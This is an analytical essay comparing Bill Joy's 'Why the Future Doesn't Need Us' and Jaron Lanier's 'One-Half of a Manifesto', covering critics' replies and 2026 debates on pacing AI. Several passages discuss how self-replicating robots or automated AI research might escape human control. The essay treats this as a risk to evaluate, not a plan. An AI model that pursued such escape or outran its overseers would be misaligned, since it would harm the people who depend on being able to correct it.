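# Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" and Jaron Lanier's "One-Half of a Manifesto" (2000)

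## The two essays and the predictions they answered

Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* and Jaron Lanier's *One-Half of a Manifesto* are essays about whether new technology, especially intelligent machines, will bring the human species to an end. Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote his for the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, published his that autumn on Edge, a website for scientists and writers, and *Wired* printed it in December. Both men were responding to the same few books, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the engineer Eric Drexler forecast machines that would outthink people or build almost anything from single molecules. Joy found the forecasts credible and alarming, while Lanier thought the forecasters had confused theoretical computers with the ones people actually own.

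Joy and Lanier had both worked with software for many years. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, Joy wrote the text editor vi, and Salon's *Killjoy* (2000) credits him as principal designer of the Berkeley version of Unix, an operating system (the software that runs a computer's other programs). He then worked for Darpa, the Pentagon's research agency, putting Berkeley Unix on the Internet and making it reliable. In the early 1980s he joined the founders of Sun, where he helped to design three families of microprocessors and the programming language Java. *Wired*'s note to his essay adds that he co-chaired a presidential commission on the future of research in information technology. Joy writes that he has spent 20 years trying to make computers as reliable as he wants them to be, that they are "not nearly there yet", and that he never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.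 He admits to entering the wider debate as a generalist, so his experience lends more weight to his views on computing than to his views on biology and nanotechnology.

Lanier coined the term "virtual reality" before he turned 25, according to a profile in Metroactive, and founded the company VPL to build the equipment for it. In 2000 he was lead scientist of the National Tele-Immersion Initiative, a research program meant to let people in distant places meet in one simulated room. Unix, the system on which Joy made his reputation, is one of Lanier's examples of bad software. Lanier recalls that he had hated Unix since the 1970s and that it pained him that the great hope of 2000 was Linux, which he regarded as Unix under a new name.

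### From a hotel bar to *Wired*

Joy traces his unease to George Gilder's Telecosm conference in the autumn of 1998, where he and Kurzweil both spoke. Kurzweil had invented the first reading machine for the blind, and Joy respected his record of imagining a technology and then building it. After the sessions, Joy was in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over. Searle and Kurzweil resumed an argument from a panel they had just shared, which Joy had missed. Kurzweil held that technology would improve at an accelerating rate and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious, an objection Joy does not pursue in the essay. Until that evening Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and he was shaken to hear a strong case, from someone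 he admired, that they might arrive soon.

Kurzweil gave Joy part of a preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which predicts that humans will gain near immortality by becoming one with their machines. Lanier later ran the dates in Kurzweil's forecast together, putting the moment of upheaval at "maybe in about the year 2020". In July 2001 Kurzweil set out three separate dates in *One Half of an Argument* (2001). By 2020, $1,000 would buy hardware with the capacity to emulate a human brain. The software would take until around 2030, and he expected most of it to come from studying the brain region by region and copying its methods. The "singularity", which he defined there as the time when nonbiological intelligence dominates the purely biological kind, would follow in perhaps 2040 or 2050. So Kurzweil did not believe that speed alone would make a computer think. He allowed ten years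 for the software to catch up, and much of his disagreement with Lanier was about whether that was anywhere near enough.

One passage in Kurzweil's book troubled Joy most. It describes what might happen to people once machines can do everything better than they can, and the reader learns only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote it. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy calls the bombings murderous and criminally insane, but he also "saw some merit in the reasoning", and he began handing friends the book and watching their reaction when they found out who had written the passage.

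Around the same time, Joy came across Moravec's *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. Moravec, a founder of the large robotics program at Carnegie Mellon, compares robots to the placental mammals of North America, which took only a few thousand years to eliminate almost all of South America's marsupials after the isthmus of Panama joined the continents. He reasons that superior robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market, because robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford the necessities of life. Governments could tax the robots' output to keep humans in high style, perhaps for a long while, but he expects the robots to succeed us in the end and does not seem to mind. In a description of the book in a thread on the technology forum Slashdot, the machines are "children of our minds", and many of our descendants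 choose to upload themselves into computers and live forever.

Joy next flew to Los Angeles to discuss this with Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, whose knowledge of the physical and information sciences he trusted more than anyone else's. Over dinner, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This did not reassure Joy, who noticed that Hillis had told Kurzweil he would happily take a silicon body if it let him live to 200.

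Drexler's forecast was the oldest. Joy had read his *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s and remembered it as a cheerful book. It describes nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the atomic scale, and centers on the assembler, a molecular machine that could build nearly any product. In a later book, Drexler and his co-authors imagined assemblers providing very cheap solar power, cures for cancer and the common cold, and goods of every kind for no more than the cost of wood. Conversations with physicists then convinced Joy that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he turned to other things. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy reread *Engines of Creation* and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers, where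 Drexler warns that runaway replicators could destroy the living world. He now judged those dangers greater than Drexler had.

### Moore's law and Joy's dates

Hasslacher's news also changed what Joy expected of ordinary computers. Moore's law is the observation that computing power for a given cost doubles about every 18 months to two years. Joy knew the trend firsthand as a chip designer, and until 1999 he had thought it might last only until about 2010, when components would begin to reach physical limits. He now believed that molecular electronics could sustain that pace, or a faster one, for another 30 years. He concluded that by 2030 we would probably be able to build machines "a million times as powerful as the personal computers of today".

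The million is simple compounding. If power doubles every *d* months, then after *n* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*n*/*d*). Thirty years is 360 months, and 360 divided by 18 gives 20 doublings:

2^20 = 1,048,576.

A small change in the doubling time changes the result greatly. Doubling every two years gives 15 doublings in 30 years, a factor of 32,768, and does not reach a factor of a million until 2040. Doubling every year, the rate Kurzweil gave in 2001 for the price-performance of processors, gives a factor of about a billion in 30 years.

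Lanier does the same calculation as Joy and reaches the same forecast for hardware. He assumes that computers double in speed about every year and a half, and supposes that one a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years.

The two essays differ over what more powerful hardware will bring. Joy writes that the coming advances in computing power "seem to make it possible by 2030" to build an intelligent robot, and he thinks it is a small step from there to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. The date rests on processing power alone. Joy doesn't explain where the robot's software would come from and relies on Kurzweil and Moravec for that, although he says in the same essay that the capacity to think is clearly absent from the machines he has designed. He expects the breakthrough that would enable assemblers "quite likely within the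 next 20 years", so by about 2020. This date is a guess about markets as much as chemistry, because it assumes that molecular electronics would mature quickly, make a great deal of money within the decade and draw investment into every other kind of nanotechnology.

### The first notices

The first press notice came on March 13, as the April issue of *Wired* went on sale, when John Markoff (2000) reported that Joy was "breaking ranks" with a habitually optimistic industry. Markoff treated Joy's identity as most of the news, since such warnings had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Nathan Myhrvold, the chief technology officer of Microsoft, then on leave, disagreed with Joy, telling Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions about technology for as long as technology had existed. Joy had also written a much more optimistic cover article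 for the March 6 issue of *Fortune*, which he told Markoff dealt with short-term matters in the computer industry. His remedy in the *Wired* essay was to give up certain research, but he said he doubted that anyone could rein in development in the commercial world. Asked whether a technological species could expect to survive, he answered yes, "but not without additional care".

Other papers stated the message more starkly. The Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) appeared the next day and opened with supersmart machines forcing mankind into extinction. That is one of Joy's fears, but probably not the largest. By March 17, The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on the Kaczynski quotation when Joy's main concern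 was destructive self-replication.

### Lanier on Edge and in *Wired*

Lanier's essay surely first appeared in September 2000, although its page on Edge is dated November 10 and Edge's *archive 2000* (2000) lists it under November 11. Kurzweil's website, which reprinted Lanier's *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"* (2000) the following summer, gives September 2000 as the original date. Kurzweil also cites a comment on the essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks from September 25. Eugene Leitl (2000), in *Lanier's losing his edge?*, pasted the text into an email list on September 29 and complained that Edge had broken it into 14 separate pages. Willard McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, recommended the essay to humanities scholars on October 22 and could already quote replies from the historian George Dyson and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The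 November dates probably mark a revision of the page, since Lanier was then adding his answers to the critics, along with his *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), which Edge published on November 20.

The replies to Lanier matter because his essay appeared on Edge, where invited scientists and writers answer essays in a section called the Reality Club. The section takes its name from an informal circle of intellectuals that met from 1981 to 1996 in places such as Chinese restaurants, artists' lofts and living rooms, where members presented their work knowing that the others would challenge it. Edge, whose publisher is the literary agent John Brockman, took the club online in 1996. Thirteen people answered Lanier, including Dennett and the writer Kevin Kelly, whom he names in the essay as people whose thinking he disputes. Lanier says at the start that he is addressing his own circle, many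 of whom hold some version of the beliefs he attacks. A reader on MetaFilter (2000), a community weblog, recommended the Edge text over the magazine's in December because it came with the Reality Club replies.

The manifesto is "one half" because it contains only the attack. Lanier did not want readers to mistake it for a "glum rejection of digital technology", and he says he was more delighted than ever to be working in computer science. A full manifesto would also have described and promoted the computer culture he saw flourishing around the world, which was mostly independent of the technological elite and implicitly at odds with its doctrines. Kurzweil credited Lanier with this other half and added that it was not always clear that Joy had one.

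*Wired* ran Lanier's essay in its December issue. *Cybernetic Totalism* (Emergent Epistemology Salon, 2008) gives the magazine's subtitle as "Why stupid software will save the future from neo-Darwinian machines". The subtitle fits one of Lanier's arguments but describes the essay as a whole poorly. Brockman's introduction on Edge begins with Lanier's worry about the future of human culture, and the essay ends with it.

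Joy argues that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) will give individuals and small groups the power to set off disasters that copy themselves and spread. He sees no defense that would be safe or ready in time, and concludes that humanity must give up the most dangerous lines of research. Lanier argues that machines will not escape their makers' control, because software does not improve as hardware does and large programs are brittle. He instead fears influential people who believe otherwise, build that belief into the systems everyone else must use, and attribute to machines what particular people are still responsible for.

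## Joy's argument from self-replication to giving up research

Joy's argument is scattered through his essay, among memories of his career and long quotations. Put in order, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The GNR technologies lead to things that can copy themselves: germs, molecular machines, robots.
2. Making such things takes knowledge, but no rare materials or large facilities.
3. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to cause destruction, by accident or on purpose, on a scale that only states could reach before.
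4. Companies are developing these technologies for profit and in competition with one another, and nothing is slowing them down.
5. Shields against runaway replicators would come too late, or would be as dangerous as the replicators.
6. So humanity must give up the most dangerous technologies, by not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy argues for giving up research by eliminating the alternatives. He considers shields and emigration into space, which would leave most people behind and might carry the problem along. He rejects both and calls relinquishment "the only realistic alternative I see". His argument depends on having considered all the realistic alternatives, and several of his critics proposed something he had left out.

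### One bomb and one replicator

Joy observes that a bomb goes off once, while one self-copying robot can become many. Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and takes an hour to build a copy of itself. After *n* hours there are 2^*n* machines:

- after 60 hours, 2^60 ≈ 1.15 × 10^18 machines, weighing a little over a tonne;
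- after 100 hours, 2^100 ≈ 1.27 × 10^30 machines, weighing over a trillion tonnes, roughly the dry weight of all life on Earth.

The first tonne takes two and a half days and the rest takes another 40 hours, so an attacker doesn't need a stockpile. Destroying 99.9 percent of the machines sets them back only about ten hours, because ten doublings multiply the survivors by 1,024. A defender therefore has to find nearly every copy.

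The calculation assumes that every machine always finds material and energy, but real replicators run short of both. Bacteria in the middle of a colony starve, and an epidemic runs out of people to infect. So the doubling explains why a single release could matter, but we can't use it to predict how far a particular replicator would spread.

Joy had spent much of his career on computer networks, where messages can also multiply out of control. He says the worst outcome there is a disabled machine or network, whereas GNR replicators could cause damage in the physical world. He combines this danger with the second premise in the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", meaning catastrophic harm that requires know-how but no rare materials or large facilities. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had required, at least for a time, raw materials that were effectively unobtainable and information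 that governments guarded closely.

### Plague, gray goo and a robot species

Joy treats three rather different dangers together. His main worry about genetic engineering is an engineered plague like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven insane by the murder of his family, releases a disease that kills widely but selectively. Making such a plague doesn't require an intelligent machine, and pathogens already replicate themselves. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the danger and expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb.

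Gray goo is a hypothetical accident in which self-replicating molecular machines consume the living world. It doesn't require intelligence either. Drexler's example is a tough, omnivorous artificial "bacterium" that outcompetes real ones and reduces the biosphere to dust in days, and Joy thinks a simple laboratory accident could start it. But someone would have to build the replicator first. Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, recalled being depressed for months about gray goo after reading Drexler, but wrote that nanotechnology enthusiasts then found it harder to design than they had imagined, and that nobody had built John von Neumann's self-replicating machine in the half century since he described it. Toth-Fejel added that anyone able to design such a machine could fairly easily make it incapable of mutating. That would help prevent accidents, but it would hardly stop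 a designer who wanted the machine to spread.

Brown and Duguid (2000), two researchers at Xerox, made a related point that April in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They wrote that simulations run by Drexler and a colleague at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto had shown that molecular devices were possible in theory. No one had laid out a detailed route from the simulations to working systems, which Brown and Duguid thought were probably decades away. Joy expected an assembler by about 2020, but none had been built by then.

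Only the robot species depends on intelligent machines. Joy suggests that self-replication may be easier than people think, citing a report of a peptide of just 32 amino acids that catalyzes its own synthesis. Brown and Duguid accuse futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", and one of their examples is the leap from replicating peptides to a robot species. They are right that Joy skips most of the steps. But they also wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, and language models have long since exceeded that competence.

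The premises fit some of these dangers better than others. A plague is the clearest case of a small group doing vast harm with knowledge and ordinary equipment. Intelligent robots, as Joy describes them, would come out of corporate laboratories, so the worry about them is mainly about competition. Joy gives no probability for any of the three dangers. He cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil's remark that humanity has a better than even chance of coming through, but neither estimate is for a particular technology.

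### Are there no brakes, and no shields?

Brown and Duguid mainly object to the claim that nothing is slowing the work down. They recall that futurists in the 1950s predicted a small nuclear reactor in every home. Protesters, regulators, treaties, and worried neighbors of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl then slowed nuclear power to a crawl. Genetic engineering was meeting similar resistance when Joy wrote. Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds, and the makers of modified foods faced consumer boycotts. Forecasters who look only at the technology miss this resistance, and a loud warning like Joy's helps lead a society to act.

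This is a good reply about companies, which need customers and permits, but a weaker one about a lone biologist, who needs neither. The nuclear example is also awkward because some of the resistance came after accidents. Society could learn from Three Mile Island because the damage was limited, but Joy fears that the first serious accident with a replicator would leave no chance to learn.

Joy bases his argument against shields on one case, Drexler's proposed immune system for the biosphere, made of molecular machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy answers that it could develop autoimmune problems and attack the biosphere itself. He also quotes Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local missile defenses might let "only" a few percent of missiles through but that the national umbrella planned under Reagan was nonsense. Letting a few percent through would be even worse with replicators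 than with missiles, because replicators multiply. Joy then extends his conclusion to robotics and genetic engineering in a couple of sentences, with no separate argument, though it isn't obvious why a vaccine, for example, should be as dangerous as the disease.

Kurzweil offered computer viruses as a test case. Many people write these self-replicating programs, yet the defenses developed in response had kept the damage below a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks. He added that people would respond far more intensely to a replicator that killed. That may be true, but people learned to defend computers through many failures that did tolerable damage, so the analogy is more reassuring about many small outbreaks than about one very large one.

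### What relinquishment would involve

Joy's model for giving up research is the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. As he tells it, the government saw that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue nations or terrorists could then easily copy them, and concluded that the country would be safer if it never developed them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 turned this choice into international law. Joy hoped that cutting nuclear arsenals to perhaps 100 weapons worldwide would help build a habit of giving up dangerous technologies.

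Joy concedes that verification would be difficult, especially where forbidden work is hard to tell from legitimate work. He therefore wants a system like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as physical laboratories. Because GNR research is mostly commercial, companies would have to reveal work they regard as trade secrets, in return for new protections for intellectual property. Joy expects strong resistance to the loss of privacy. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, and would need the courage to report violations even if the personal consequences were serious.

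The biological weapons precedent is weaker than Joy suggests. The 1972 convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program for years after signing it. The American decision also gave up only the weapons and did not restrict biological research. Joy wants to limit the pursuit of knowledge itself, but he never names a field or an experiment he would stop.

Joy's critics concentrated on this gap. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could choose correctly. In the excerpts in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he points out that we can't say even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society on balance, while Joy wants such judgments made in advance. Kurzweil took Joy to be proposing an end to whole fields such as nanotechnology. He argued that cancer patients would lose treatments, that any country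 that stopped would commit "economic suicide", and that research would go underground, leaving the deadliest expertise to the least responsible people. He also argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because it followed from a trend toward smaller parts in all of technology.

Kurzweil favored "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. One example was the proposed guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute against building anything that can replicate in a natural environment. Another was a design in which a molecular machine carries no instructions for copying itself and has to fetch them from a secure central server. Living cells carry their own instructions, so this safeguard is impossible in biology, where the danger was nearest.

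I think the most serious difficulty comes from Joy's own premises.

If a few people can do enormous harm with knowledge and ordinary equipment, there is more reason for a ban, but the ban is also harder to enforce because inspectors have to find those few people, who need nothing more than ordinary equipment.

The nuclear analogy has the same problem. Joy uses the Manhattan Project to show how research acquires momentum, and this part of the comparison holds up well, since the physicists had feared a German bomb but kept going after Germany surrendered. But he admits that 1945 was the simpler case. Nuclear technology separated reasonably well into military and commercial uses, which GNR does not. Monitors could also detect nuclear tests and measure radioactivity, and national laboratories could keep results secret. Even with those advantages, the plan for international control that the United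 States put to the United Nations in 1946 failed, and the arms race followed. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, a reply published on one of Kurzweil's websites, argues that if governments could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, they will hardly stop every company and hidden group from working on GNR. It adds that coercion would only turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia.

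### Joy and Kurzweil on the 1918 flu

Joy kept campaigning after the essay. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, counted at least one follow-up article or talk a week by October 2000. Kurzweil still rejected relinquishment. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Kurzweil and Joy on the 21st century* (2003), he called it "completely ineffectual as a strategy" because the technologies were advancing on hundreds of fronts. He said there was no choice but to prepare defenses.

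Two years later, Kurzweil and Joy found a case they agreed on. Scientists had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed 50 million people, and the US health department had published its full genome in a public database. In *A recipe for destruction* (2005), they called publishing the genome "extremely foolish". They thought it more dangerous than publishing the design of an atomic bomb, because using it would require no plutonium or enriched uranium, and because a highly contagious virus could kill tens of millions of people or more, while a bomb in a modern city might kill a million. They proposed that scientists publish particular insights, such as which mutation might explain the virus's virulence, but share the complete sequence only under security assurances. They also wanted international agreements to limit such publications, and a new Manhattan Project to develop defenses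 against biological viruses.

Joy had moved some way toward Kurzweil's position. He was now asking for restrictions on one kind of document, a very fine-grained form of relinquishment, and for a large investment in the kind of defense he had dismissed in 2000. The episode also fits badly with his emphasis on commerce, because the pressure to publish came from the norms of open science. Government and university scientists did the work, and the journal *Science* required them to deposit the genome as a condition of publishing their paper. Kurzweil and Joy conceded that withdrawing the genome would be like trying to get the horses back into the barn.

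### The premises in 2026

A recent experiment bears on whether knowledge is enough. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the Internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no effect.

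So 144 of 153 people did not finish, although they had published knowledge and all the equipment they needed. This counts against the idea that knowledge alone is sufficient, at least if knowledge means what one can read, because manual skill matters too. But Joy's imagined attacker was a trained molecular biologist, and a trial with novices can't show what such a person could do. The models have also improved since the trial. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. The company says the model's weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human expertise.

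Joy's difficulty in telling forbidden work from legitimate work has also arisen with these models. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the model's blocks on biology by about 85 percent because they were stopping too many harmless requests, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. The following month, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development.

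People inside the AI industry now say much of what Joy said. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to control them, and that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure. This is close to Joy's fear of robots that make evolved copies of themselves, except that it concerns software. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the work, but they did not ask for a halt.

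Some restraints on AI already existed, as Brown and Duguid would have expected. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model after officials examined its capabilities. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators placed inside companies, and would set speed limits to keep AI systems from taking over all the work of improving AI. Yet Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. He wants people to slow their pursuit of knowledge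 that Joy wanted them to leave alone permanently.

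## Lanier's argument that bad software prevents runaway machines

Lanier expected bad software to hold back intelligent machines, so he proposed nothing like relinquishment for them. He disputed the last two of the six beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". The fifth is that Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed and size. The sixth is that biology and physics will merge with computer science, making life and matter as easy to change as software is supposed to be, and that computers will soon overwhelm people. The sixth belief depends on the fifth, because someone has to write the program that starts the process before machines can design their own successors. Lanier saw "absolutely no evidence" that humans could write it. He said the believers therefore hope that computers will somehow become smart on their own.

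Cave reports in *Artificial Stupidity*, a 2001 interview, that Lanier spent much of his 20s trying to make software that wasn't brittle, with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as his mentor. He failed, and his own virtual-reality programming language often crashed.

### Brittleness

Lanier writes that software breaks before it bends, so it "demands perfection in a universe that prefers ...". One wrong character can stop a program, whereas a bridge usually survives a bad rivet. The problem is worse in large programs, because newer code relies on old code, and the pieces come from different settings and are incompatible in small ways. Eventually the old choices become too hard to change, which is called lock-in. Programmers could make their successors' work easier by planning ahead, but they seldom do, because faster processors create pressure to release new versions quickly. Moore's law therefore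 makes software worse in some respects.

Kurzweil replied that complex software need not be fragile. Programs that land aircraft or monitor patients in critical care rarely fail, and he knew of no crash caused by automated landing software. This is a good answer to the claim that all large programs are unreliable, but Lanier's claim was narrower. He wrote that it is "essentially impossible" to make computers do complex tasks in a way that is both reliable and modifiable, and that we can only approximate this at great expense. Landing software is reliable partly because engineers change it cautiously and test every change at length. A machine that kept redesigning itself would have to stay reliable through constant change, and Kurzweil's examples don't show that this is possible.

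In the part of his reply that McCarty quotes, the historian George Dyson welcomes bad code: "Let us praise sloppy instructions." He recalls a 1956 paper by John von Neumann on building reliable organisms from unreliable components, and says it makes no difference whether the code or the hardware is lousy. He calls the clutter of old subroutines and crashing operating systems a "primordial soup" and says it pushes computing toward methods that tolerate faults, like those of molecular biology, where molecules find each other by matching shapes rather than by exact address.

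Dyson's equivalence is doubtful, because extra copies of a component help when the copies fail at different times, but a mistake in a program is present in every copy. His broader idea has held up better, since today's language models cope easily with misspelled and incomplete instructions. If he is right, bad software could lead to lifelike machines, which Dyson himself says should unsettle technophobes.

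### The slow laptop

Lanier illustrates the gap between hardware and software with an indexing program, which reads every file so that the user can later search by content. On the laptop he owned ten years before the essay, indexing took about an hour. His laptop in 2000 was much faster in every respect, but he had to let the program run overnight.

Suppose that his data and his processor's speed had both grown 100 times. Running time is the number of steps divided by the speed:

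- A linear method, which takes *n* steps for *n* items, needs 100 times as many steps. The time changes by a factor of 100 / 100 = 1, so the job still takes an hour.
- A quadratic method, which compares every item with every other, needs 100² = 10,000 times as many steps. The time grows by a factor of 10,000 / 100 = 100, so the job takes 100 hours, or more than four days.

Lanier says surprisingly few essential algorithms are linear. But indexing is usually close to linear, so his second explanation, that hard disk capacity had grown faster than connection speed, fits the laptop better. If a disk held 100 times as much and the connection was only ten times as fast, just reading the files would take ten hours.

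Even Joy's million-fold faster machine would be limited on problems where the work grows faster than the number of items. If the work grows with the square of the number of items, the machine could handle only 1,000 times as many in the same time. If each new item doubles the work, as when a program tries every combination of yes-or-no choices, it could handle only 20 more items, because 2^20 is about a million. Kurzweil answers that the brain does its work in real time with connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits. That is good evidence that efficient methods exist for whatever brains do, but we can't infer from it how soon anyone will find them.

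Kurzweil also thought that Lanier had forgotten how bad old computers were. He said programs respond slowly because users keep asking for more functions, and he invited Lanier to try doing real work on a 15-year-old machine. In 1985, $5,000 bought speech recognition software with a 1,000-word vocabulary that needed three hours of training. By 2001, $50 bought software with a 100,000-word vocabulary that needed five minutes. Lanier had admitted that speech recognition had improved, but held that the core techniques of software hadn't kept up with hardware.

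Kurzweil's own figures support Lanier on that point. Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled only about every six years. At that rate it would grow 32-fold (2^5) in 30 years, while hardware, which he estimated doubles every year, would improve about a billionfold.

Kurzweil bases the six-year doubling time on his own experience. He says that three or four people could now do in a few months what a dozen or more people, 25 years earlier, had needed at least a year to do. If "a few months" means four, the gain is at least tenfold, and doubling every six years would make it 18-fold. So Kurzweil, too, thought that programmers were falling far behind the hardware, and he needed another source for the software of intelligence.

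### Can software improve itself?

Better software might come from evolution, in which programs vary at random and the best are kept. Lanier enjoyed taking part in such research, but more than a decade of work worldwide had produced only isolated successes and had not improved software in general. He writes, "So, while I love Darwin, I won't count on him to write code." He thinks evolution is brilliant at optimizing but poor at strategy, since it made marvelous feet and fins but never a wheel.

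Lanier also argues that software and living things both build up layers that change at different speeds, like an operating system and the applications that run on it, and that the fast layers can't change very much. Germs soon adapt to a new drug but would need a very long time to evolve into owls. Programmers could write a Java applet (a small program for a web page) quickly, but it looked much like every other applet. Some of his colleagues hoped that a neural network running on Linux might grow large and fast enough to have an insight and rewrite its own operating system. Lanier suggests, by analogy, that the trade-off between speed and scope might rule this out. If the forecasts have any credibility, he writes, whether software is unwieldy by nature is the most important question for the future of mankind.

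Kurzweil agreed that a huge evolutionary program would not arrive at human intelligence by itself, and pointed to progress on his plan to copy the brain. Lloyd Watts had already modeled more than a dozen of the brain's hearing regions in software, and a speech recognizer using these models could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil added that intelligence does not necessarily require an enormous hand-written program. He estimated that the genome contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, yet it produces a brain with 100 trillion connections because growth and experience supply the rest of the information. Neural networks and other self-organizing methods, he argued, could likewise become complex without the brittleness of explicit rules. The point about self-organizing methods was his best reply, because most of Lanier's evidence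 came from programs that people write line by line.

Lanier considered three likely futures for the tiny robots, or nanobots, of the forecasts:

- They are everywhere but run old software, such as Linux. "Good video games will be available, anyway," he remarks.
- They evolve as fast as natural nanobots, and so don't do much for millions of years.
- They do new things soon but depend on humans.

Lanier says humans stay in control in each case he lists. He leaves out the case Joy fears, in which nanobots soon do new things without human help, so the list's strength depends on the arguments behind it.

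Lanier expects that if hardware keeps improving and software stays mediocre, maintaining computers will occupy almost everyone alive within 20 or 30 years, creating a "planet of helpdesks". He had argued elsewhere that this would be a great thing because it would bring full employment. He also calls the maddening features of computers our species' best insurance for long-term survival.

### Hand-picked curves

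After speaking at the same event as Kurzweil in Atlanta, Lanier wrote a postscript about the exponential curves in Kurzweil's slides. He asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. By choosing points the same way, Lanier argued, a pessimist could start with Sputnik and Apollo, continue through the space shuttle to the recent failed missions to Mars, and "prove" that space exploration was declining. He added that real trends also end. Dinosaurs grew larger in a kind of arms race, and Lanier joked that a "Kurzweilosaurus" might have predicted descendants as big as the universe.

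Lanier's most useful example is a 1966 forecast in *Time* magazine that automation would free every American from working for a living by 2000. He says technology and productivity did grow exponentially, but so did some of the things that worked against the forecast. Population growth, for instance, can absorb an exponential increase in resources. A forecaster can therefore be right about a trend but wrong about its result.

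Kurzweil replied that adding more points only made his trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier really thought some calculating device from 1901 had better price-performance than one from 2001. He said each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then very fast, then leveling off. Computing had passed through five such technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and engineers had moved to the next whenever one leveled off. He called dinosaurs a poor comparison because greater size may or may not help an animal, while cheaper computing always helps.

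This answers Lanier for computing hardware, where anyone can measure cost and speed. It is less convincing for Kurzweil's chart of life on Earth, which runs from events like the Cambrian explosion to modern inventions, because whoever draws the chart chooses the milestones. It also doesn't address Lanier's distinction between quantity and quality, since a graph of the falling cost of calculation can't show that programs are getting better.

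Kurzweil also attributed Lanier's doubts to what he called "engineer's pessimism". He recalled that in 1985, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome were skeptical of a plan to finish it in 15 years. People who struggle with a problem every day may well underestimate how fast their whole field is moving. But Joy had struggled with software just as long as Lanier, and he believed Kurzweil's forecasts.

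### Does fragile software make machines harmless?

Joy calls software and hardware "so fragile" and says we tend to overestimate our design abilities. He has struggled throughout his career to build reliable systems, so he thinks it more than likely that the future will turn out worse than optimists imagine. Lanier has had the same experience, but he concludes that machines will never become powerful enough to take over.

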